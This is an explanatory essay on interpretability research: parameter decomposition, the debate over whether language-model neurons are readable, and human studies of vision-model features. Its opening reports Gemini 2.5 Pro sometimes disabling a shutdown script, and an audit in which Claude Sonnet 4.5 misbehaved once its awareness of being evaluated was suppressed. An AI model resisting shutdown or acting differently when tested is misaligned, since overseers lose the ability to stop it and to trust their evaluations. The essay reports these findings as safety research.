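The DeepMind team decided to stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. For example, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was trying to follow conflicting instructions to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

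They also mention Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers subtracted a direction linked to evaluation awareness and the model then misbehaved in ways the ordinary tests had missed. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, already doubted the larger goal. In the introduction to an interview, Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

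Critics worry that this approach will miss important discoveries. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that researchers can rarely predict how an important discovery will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its applications. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if internal methods have to beat methods that need fewer resources on every task, those that score well will survive whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This worry seems fair, though methods judged only by whether they produce readable features can apparently also succeed on random networks.

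Other researchers still try to reverse-engineer whole networks, but they take apart the parameters instead of the activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed an early version of this method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They argue that a transcoder's weights have no direct relation to the model's own, so even a good transcoder doesn't show engineers which parameters to edit or how the model will behave on new kinds of text.

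Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token, and training pushes it to mark as few as possible. The model must give nearly the same output no matter which combination of the other pieces the researchers remove.

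Testing different combinations of pieces matters because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Removing only one changes the value by 5, which shows that this conclusion was wrong. The 2026 version searches for the most damaging combination, which is a stricter test than removing pieces at random.

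On this small model, the pieces were about as readable as transcoder features and gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. The method also worked on attention layers, including computations spread over several heads, which Anthropic's graphs leave unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues then used what they had learned to manually change how the model predicts emoticons. But K2-Horizon has more than 5,000 times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works near that size.

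Another option is to train networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a network's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. However, the networks were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also reported early attempts to use a sparse network to explain an existing ordinary one. The sparse network would then be another replacement model, and researchers would again have to check that it computes its answers the same way as the original.

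## Are a large model's neurons readable or tangled?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders largely because they thought a language model's own neurons were too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken, although Cammarata's own work on InceptionV1 had helped convince people of it. If neurons are readable, researchers can study the model itself and avoid the errors that sparse autoencoders and transcoders introduce. The evidence so far suggests that neurons in current language models are much easier to label than most people thought. But even with a good label for every neuron, much of how the model works would remain unexplained.

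### Cat faces and car fronts

To find out what a neuron in an image classifier does, researchers usually start with the images that activate it most. For many neurons in InceptionV1, those images have something obvious in common, such as a curve or a dog's head. But one well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

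Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to read because their activations are ambiguous. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, we can't tell from its activation which one is in the picture without checking other neurons. A circuit that includes this neuron also appears to mix cats with cars. In InceptionV1's last layer, researchers found almost no neurons they could easily interpret.

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit that seemed to explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. A feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons that detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This became the standard example of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

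### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard showed that a network can learn to overlap features. They trained tiny networks on features they had made up, so they knew exactly what each network had to represent. The network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has its own direction, a column of W. Because h has only two numbers, at most two of the five directions can be perpendicular. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. It stored all five when each was active only rarely, and their directions then pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

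In a pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so a feature with a strength of 1 also gives each of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. The two far corners get −0.81, which the max function turns into zero. A small negative bias removes the neighbours' false readings too, and slightly longer directions bring the true reading back to 1, so the network recovers any single feature perfectly.

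The network does much worse when two features are active at once. If their directions lie on either side of a third feature's, they partly cancel, and their sum points in the third feature's direction. The network then outputs about 0.45 for the absent feature and fails to detect the two that are present. So overlapping works only if features rarely occur together. The researchers found that as features became rarer, a network could switch abruptly from leaving out a feature to storing it. They also found that in more dimensions the directions formed other regular shapes, such as tetrahedra.

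If we treat the two numbers in h as neurons, both are polysemantic. When one corner of the pentagon lies on the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation rises for three of the features and falls for the other two.

### Room for a million features

A common width for a language model's residual stream is 4,096 dimensions, which gives 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones.

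To see how nearly, suppose we pick two directions at random and turn the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other. That direction has a length of 1, so its 4,096 squared coordinates add up to 1 and average 1/4,096. The cosine therefore has a typical size of

1 / √4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

Even among a million random directions, the closest pair would be about 84° apart.

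Small overlaps add up when many features are active. To read one feature, a later layer can multiply the activation vector by that feature's direction. If the feature is absent and 50 others are active with a strength of 1, the reading is the sum of 50 small cosines. About half are negative, so they largely cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of their number:

√50 / 64 ≈ 0.11

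A later neuron will rarely make an error if it counts the feature as present whenever the reading is above 0.5. The table shows what happens as more features become active, assuming the features have random directions and equal strengths.

| Active features | Typical interference | False alarms among a million absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | About 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | About 12,000 |
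| 500 | 0.35 | About 76,000 |

A trained network could do better than this by choosing its directions, for instance by keeping features that often occur together perpendicular.

The arithmetic shows that superposition is possible, but not that large networks rely on it. The tiny networks had more features than dimensions by design, and in the main experiments the features occurred independently, so there were no related ones to group. In a real network with too few neurons, one neuron could instead respond to several similar things.

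### Unreadable neurons, or poor readers?

Two measurements from 2023 seemed to show that neurons in language models were even less interpretable than those in InceptionV1. At Anthropic, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for how interpretable they were. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a larger project that Cammarata had started, OpenAI automated the work. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, then used only that description to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

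A low score can mean that the neuron is tangled or that the description is bad. Even with the best possible descriptions, a neuron that responds to several things isn't necessarily an example of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. A commenter on the post imagines a variable that goes up when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. It would look polysemantic to anyone who had never heard of entropy, which accounts for both.

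Which explanation is right matters in practice. If networks represent unrelated features with the same neurons, researchers probably need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate them. If a neuron responds to things that are related in a way nobody has noticed, an autoencoder could split up what the network represents as a single feature.

### How Cammarata reread the early evidence

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The 26,000-word essay revisits both famous examples, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

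The circuit with the dog neurons matters more to the argument because it is the only example of its kind that Cammarata and Olah published, and Cammarata says it is the only one Cammarata ever saw. If the network had stored "car" across the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata reports that none does, and now attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation and composition.

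Composition is another way to spread one concept over several neurons. A network with separate neurons for red, squares and triangles can represent a red square by activating the red and square neurons, and a red triangle by activating the red and triangle neurons, even if it has never seen a red triangle. Each neuron still has only one meaning, so finding a concept spread across several neurons is not enough to show superposition. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* uses coloured shapes to distinguish the two, and argues that a network can use both but has to trade one off against the other.

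Cammarata also investigated why InceptionV1's last layer was so hard to read. According to the essay, flaws in the network's design made its later layers overflow, and weak tools then made them look even less coherent. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

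The network also stayed readable when Cammarata trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, we would expect the smaller versions to pack more unrelated things into each neuron, so this is fairly good evidence against superposition, at least in this network.

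The retrained InceptionV1 is weaker evidence about language models. Its last layer feeds almost directly into the scores for its 1,000 categories, so we might expect an untangled version of that layer to contain recognisable objects, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model needs. Cammarata also judged what counted as easy to interpret, although anyone can browse the retrained network and disagree.

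### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Most of the polysemanticity that remains comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and each of these can lead to others in the same way. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, because they hadn't seen how each response led to the next.

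Cammarata checked whether the same thing had happened in InceptionV1 by retraining the network's original design, which still produces messy later layers, and following the least readable neurons through training. These neurons began responding to neighbouring concepts, not unrelated ones.

This account explains how a neuron came to respond to an odd collection of things, but it is less helpful for predicting what else the neuron responds to. "Diy" could have led just as naturally to hardware shops or home repairs, so an auditor who knows how such neurons grow still has to check each one. The account also risks explaining too much, because a person who looks hard enough can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. The best protection against this is to watch the neuron during training and check that the intermediate steps appear in the right order.

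### Ninety per cent of what?

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few minor, related things. About 7% do two related things, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar for other models, including Kimi K3.

Poles come from the kind of neuron that most current language models use, which multiplies two totals:

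a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the incoming vector, and g and u are two lists of weights. The function SiLU barely changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The left-hand factor determines whether the neuron is on, and the right-hand factor can be positive or negative, so the activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. The two signs of a, called the neuron's poles, push the stream in opposite directions.

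It is reasonable to count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, because the sign shows which one is active. But a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative then counts as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and for some of those the two jobs are different.

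The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so the remaining 2–4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

The figures also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the percentages shift with such choices, and included them mainly because early readers wanted a rough number. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata also found that many of the seemingly unrelated roles the auditing tool assigned to a neuron were mistakes. For example, the *Titanic* neuron often fires when the next word is "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding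 text.

We can't conclude from comparing 90% with the 1.7% from 2023 that neurons have become 50 times as readable. GPT-2 XL is an older design, GPT-4 was worse at interpreting neurons than current models are, and OpenAI's measure required a description to predict activations, while "one main job" is a judgement about what belongs together. Running the current tools on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

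### Testing the neurons themselves

Other researchers had already questioned whether neurons are as hard to interpret as commonly thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they used this to trace circuits directly on neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), from the same month, assumed instead that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. It describes each pattern separately, and in three open models these descriptions predicted activations better than a single description of the whole neuron. The two results can both hold if neurons often respond to a few patterns each but not dozens.

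Goodfire's more technical evidence appeared on 10 November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues. The paper stud ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like K2-Horizon, divides its neurons into experts.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If the error started at 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

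A small average rise in error could hide large rises on individual tokens. Suppose the change made no difference to 99 tokens out of 100, but raised the error on the remaining one from 2 to 7.8. The average would rise by the same 2.9%, yet the probability of the correct word there would fall from about 14% to 0.04%. Someone looking for rare failures would need to know which tokens were affected.

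The figure also leaves out part of the model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues didn't touch the shared expert, a block of neurons that the model uses for every token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. If we add the 512 in the shared expert, all of which stayed on, the share they kept was

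(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in error within the same limit. The largest of the Gemma 3 models, which don't use experts, needed 21.5%. Larger models generally need more neurons per token, even when those neurons make up a smaller share of the total.

### Few jobs per neuron

Tigges and colleagues then studied what the neurons do by tracing, for each text, which earlier parts of the model drove a neuron and which later parts used its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. They sorted these small circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers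 accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Sorting by function makes sense because two texts that look unrelated to a person may require the same computation. It also makes it easier for a neuron to count as having one function. The researchers used random directions as a baseline to check that their method doesn't find a few tidy modes in anything. A random direction combines the activations of many unrelated neurons, so it should look messier than a neuron if neurons are natural units. Readability scores are hard to trust without such a comparison, because autoencoders trained on random networks had scored about as well as those trained on real ones.

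The way a model assigns tokens to experts may also make its neurons look more selective. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai found that the neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens the model sent to their expert. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

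### Can a description predict a neuron?

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is much less impressive if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. Out of a million passages, the judge will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the flagged passages. Random text is also an easy comparison. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test for the *Titanic* neuron.

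In the simulation test, the judge guessed the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers put these guesses into the model in place of the real values. They measured

share recovered = (error without neuron − error with guesses) / (error without neuron − lowest achievable error)

Where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses undid 73% of the damage caused by removing it. This is better evidence than detection because the description has to reproduce the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. But about a quarter of that effect remains unexplained, and errors could build up if researchers replaced many neurons at once, as they do across the layers of a replacement model.

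Finally, agents used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be very unlikely unless the descriptions named something that activates the neurons. But a description could pass this test and still omit something else the neuron responds to, because the agent only has to find one way to activate it.

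The results are best for strong activations, since the model depends on these most and the descriptions predict them most precisely. The results also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want explanations mainly for unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on random strings of words, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. It also suggests a useful minimum standard, that a prediction from the neurons should be more informative than just reading the prompt. If a neuron labelled "Colorado" fires on a paragraph about Denver, the label adds little to what we can already see in the text.

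### What a neuron adds

A neuron can respond to many different inputs, but whatever makes it fire, it adds a multiple of the same vector w to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's Fellows Program, studied neurons by what they add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

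Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure counts cases rather than polysemantic neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 2–4%. The finding also doesn't explain why a neuron fired. Someone who sees that the "John" neuron is active knows what it is adding, but has to look at earlier neurons to find out whether the subject is passwords or the Bible.

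They also answered two other objections to studying neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addressed researchers' worry that each layer might use its own code and that findings from one layer would not carry over to the next. Facts did involve many neurons, and researchers usually had to change a lot of them before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model retrieved it.

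None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. All 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Cammarata argues that superposition doesn't explain why neurons look messy, but it can still describe the stream well. Anyone who studies the stream without going back to the neurons has to deal with the interference.

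Neurons have had mixed results on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also mostly failed to beat ordinary probes in tests at Google DeepMind. But neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training or labels.

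### From labels to understanding

The essay set off a public argument, partly because "readable" can mean several things. It can mean that a neuron has a sensible label, that the label predicts what the neuron will do, or that researchers understand the whole network. These claims need different evidence, and the critics object mostly to the last claim.

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata is counting parts with a recognisable job, while Hilton is judging how much of the computation anyone can explain. It isn't clear how to measure either quantity precisely, and 0.01% is probably best read as "almost none".

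Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Much of the evidence about language models could fairly be called a hunch in October, when the main figures came from preliminary audits without published methods. That description is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have reported experiments. Whether the problems are any easier depends on what researchers can do with readable neurons.

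Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also thinks it stretches "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). By the standard Nanda's team set in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, better labels matter only if they improve results on practical tasks.

Small errors in the labels can matter a great deal when an explanation uses many neurons. Suppose each label is right 97% of the time, and an explanation depends on 100 neurons. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the labels are right is

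0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

An explanation can be correct overall even if some of its labels are wrong, so this doesn't mean that 95% of explanations would fail. But however good the individual labels are, researchers still have to test the explanation as a whole by changing the neurons and checking the output.

Labels also don't show how neurons work together. A person could know that one neuron detects a request for medical advice, another detects a child's way of writing and a third makes a refusal more likely, and still not know what the model does when the first two are active together. The attention layers have no neurons of this kind to label, and Anthropic's attribution graphs didn't explain those layers either.

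Cammarata has conceded some of this, saying in a reply summarised by *Media Monitor* that some people had taken the claims too far, that the findings were not a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay also makes more limited claims than some of the reactions to it. It describes the retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier, as "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand", but makes no such claim about Qwen3-32B.

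### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it benefits if customers believe neural networks are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

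Goodfire is also one of four organisations that will independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). An assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

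Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason to give more weight to work from outside the company, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sparsity before Cammarata's essay appeared. Shone and Dunlap are less independent than they might seem, because Anthropic hosted their research and has invested in Goodfire. Goodfire used models whose parameters are public, so inneratom-ai could repeat the sparsity test and find the missing shared expert. The group now plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

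## Are foundation models measurably less interpretable, and does size make it worse?

Image classifiers and language models are hard to compare directly because they take different inputs and do different jobs. It is fairer to compare image models of the same size and design that differ mainly in their training. In the most direct test so far, people found the features of four such foundation models harder to interpret than those of a network trained on labelled images. But the test covered only six models, and other measures rank those models differently. The evidence on size comes mostly from language models. Larger ones generally need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but that share contains many more neurons.

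### Six vision transformers

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from images with human labels. The other four were foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. ViT-S was smaller than the other five, which were about the same size.

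The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of the six models, then trained a simple classifier on top of each model. They gave every model the same 559 images and picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each image. As a result, they tested features that the models relied on and that did comparable jobs in each model.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded people who failed practice or attention checks, which left about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

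To score a click, they compared it with the new image's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. A click on an above-average spot scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

and a click on a below-average spot scores 0.5 × p / m. If 70% of pixels are below average and the clicked one beats 85% of them, the score is 0.75.

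The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the images that activate the feature, measured with a version of CLIP, and chance level is about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives the median click score (out of 100), plausibility and agreement for each model, along with participants' confidence.

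| Model | Learned from | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

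ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility scale is narrow, so small differences can be proportionally large. Descriptions of SigLIP's features beat chance by 0.063, about a quarter less than the 0.083 for ViT-B.

Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and lowest agreement. People can feel confident about a feature they have misunderstood, so asking them whether they understand a model is a poor way to measure its interpretability.

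### How firm is the gap?

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers made the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks using a second heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The gap between ViT-B and SigLIP remained large, at 16 points.

The choice of model for judging plausibility seems to matter less. Using CLIP as the judge could have favoured CLIP's own features, but ViT-B also beat the four foundation models with six other models as judges.

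The autoencoders are a more serious concern. They captured about 72% of the variation in ViT-B's activations but 90% in SigLIP's. The ranking of the six models by plausibility is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by how much the autoencoder captured. The autoencoders may have left out more of the hard-to-describe part of the supervised models, which would make those models look more interpretable than they are. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality doesn't explain the results, since it is nearly identical for ViT-S and ViT-B but their click scores are almost six points apart. That shows reconstruction quality isn't the only factor, but it could still account for part of the gap.

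Other measures rank the models differently. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model label autoencoder features using captions of image patches, then use each label to predict where the feature would be active. With the kind of autoencoder that Colin and colleagues used, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was lowest for a supervised vision transformer, averaging 0.04 across three image collections, compared with 0.09 for SigLIP and 0.10 for DINOv2. The same supervised model ranked first on a measure of similarity among the images that activate a feature. None of the standard measures they tested correlated strongly with the accuracy of the labels.

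The ranking of foundation models by interpretability isn't settled either. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) linked image patches to a language model's features and found that DINOv2 preserved the locations of concepts much better than CLIP did. In the click test, though, CLIP beat DINOv2 by almost nine points.

The results from Colin and colleagues deserve more weight than automated scores because they come from human judgements, which are closer to what interpretability is supposed to mean. But the results concern only the last layer of image models, five of which are the same size, and they don't show that language models are harder to interpret than image classifiers.

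### Does capability come at a cost?

If models become more capable by learning features that people lack concepts for, more capable models should be less interpretable. Colin and colleagues looked for this pattern and concluded that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The rank correlation was −0.48 between click scores and ImageNet accuracy, and −0.77 between plausibility and segmentation performance (dividing an image into labelled regions). On a test of grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero.

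None of these results was statistically significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 or below about -0.8 to meet the usual threshold for significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a real trade-off.

Locality was a better predictor. It measures how concentrated a feature's activation is within an image. For a heatmap with n pixels and values x, the formula is

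H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, H is 0 if all are equally active, 0.59 if two are equally active and the others are off, and 1 if only one is active. Locality, averaged over each model's features, correlated with click scores at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82.

Click scores should correlate somewhat with locality, because a feature that is active almost everywhere gives people no obvious place to click. Agreement doesn't depend on heatmaps in this way, so its correlation with locality is better evidence that people understand concentrated features more easily. Models whose broad similarity ratings matched people's, for example in rating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass, also tended to score higher.

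DINOv3 is a partial exception among the foundation models. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it is one of the most capable of the six. Its click score was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's, so a model can apparently gain capability without becoming harder to interpret. However, its plausibility was almost the same as DINOv2's, and CLIP matched its click score without that kind of training.

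### A flaw in the earlier test

An earlier and larger experiment found little difference between old and new models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine image models, the smallest of which was InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, and no newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Models trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than similar ones trained on about a million.

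Colin and colleagues showed that participants could often choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the images that activate a unit least include corn, and one of the two new images shows corn, a participant can pick the other one by elimination. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 model and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

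The new baselines change which model looks more interpretable. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original experiment, at 83% compared with 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 gained more over its baseline, about 26 points compared with 23. The other seven models probably have different baselines too, so small differences in their raw scores are weak evidence that one is more interpretable than another.

In the original experiment, participants also did much worse when the new images activated a unit slightly less strongly, at its 99th percentile instead of its maximum. They understood a unit's most extreme responses better than its overall behaviour.

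In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later replaced the participants with software that compares images. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 models, and they found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. Most of the correlations in the six-model experiment had the same direction. But the software chooses between two images as the participants did, with the same examples of what a unit doesn't respond to, so it may also succeed by elimination.

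The chance score also varies in the click test. A random click scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. This equals 0.5 only when half of the pixels are below average, and it falls to 0.35 for a concentrated feature with 80% of pixels below average. The supervised models have more concentrated features, so this probably puts them at a disadvantage and is unlikely to explain their lead.

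### A smaller share of a larger number

None of these experiments used language models, which vary much more in size. In November 2026, inneratom-ai reported the share of neurons that 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep per token to stay within a 2.9% limit on extra prediction error. The group had used the same limit in its check of Goodfire's results.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose by a factor of

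36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

The number also rose in the three other families of models without experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

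Much of the variation between families comes from their range of model sizes, which is 100-fold in Gemma 3 and only fourfold in Granite. The families still differ after adjusting for this range, since the number of neurons needed rose by nearly 60% per doubling of parameters in Gemma 3 and about 18% in Granite.

The members of inneratom-ai write under a pseudonym, and this was their first post on the forum LessWrong, so independent evidence is important. Some had already appeared in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), by Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, academics mainly interested in making models faster. They measured how many activations they could remove while keeping 99% of a model's accuracy on a set of tasks.

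The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needed about 50% of its neurons, which works out to about 89,000, and the 27-billion-parameter model needed about 26%, or about 345,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with inneratom-ai's because the two groups used different limits, but they show the same pattern.

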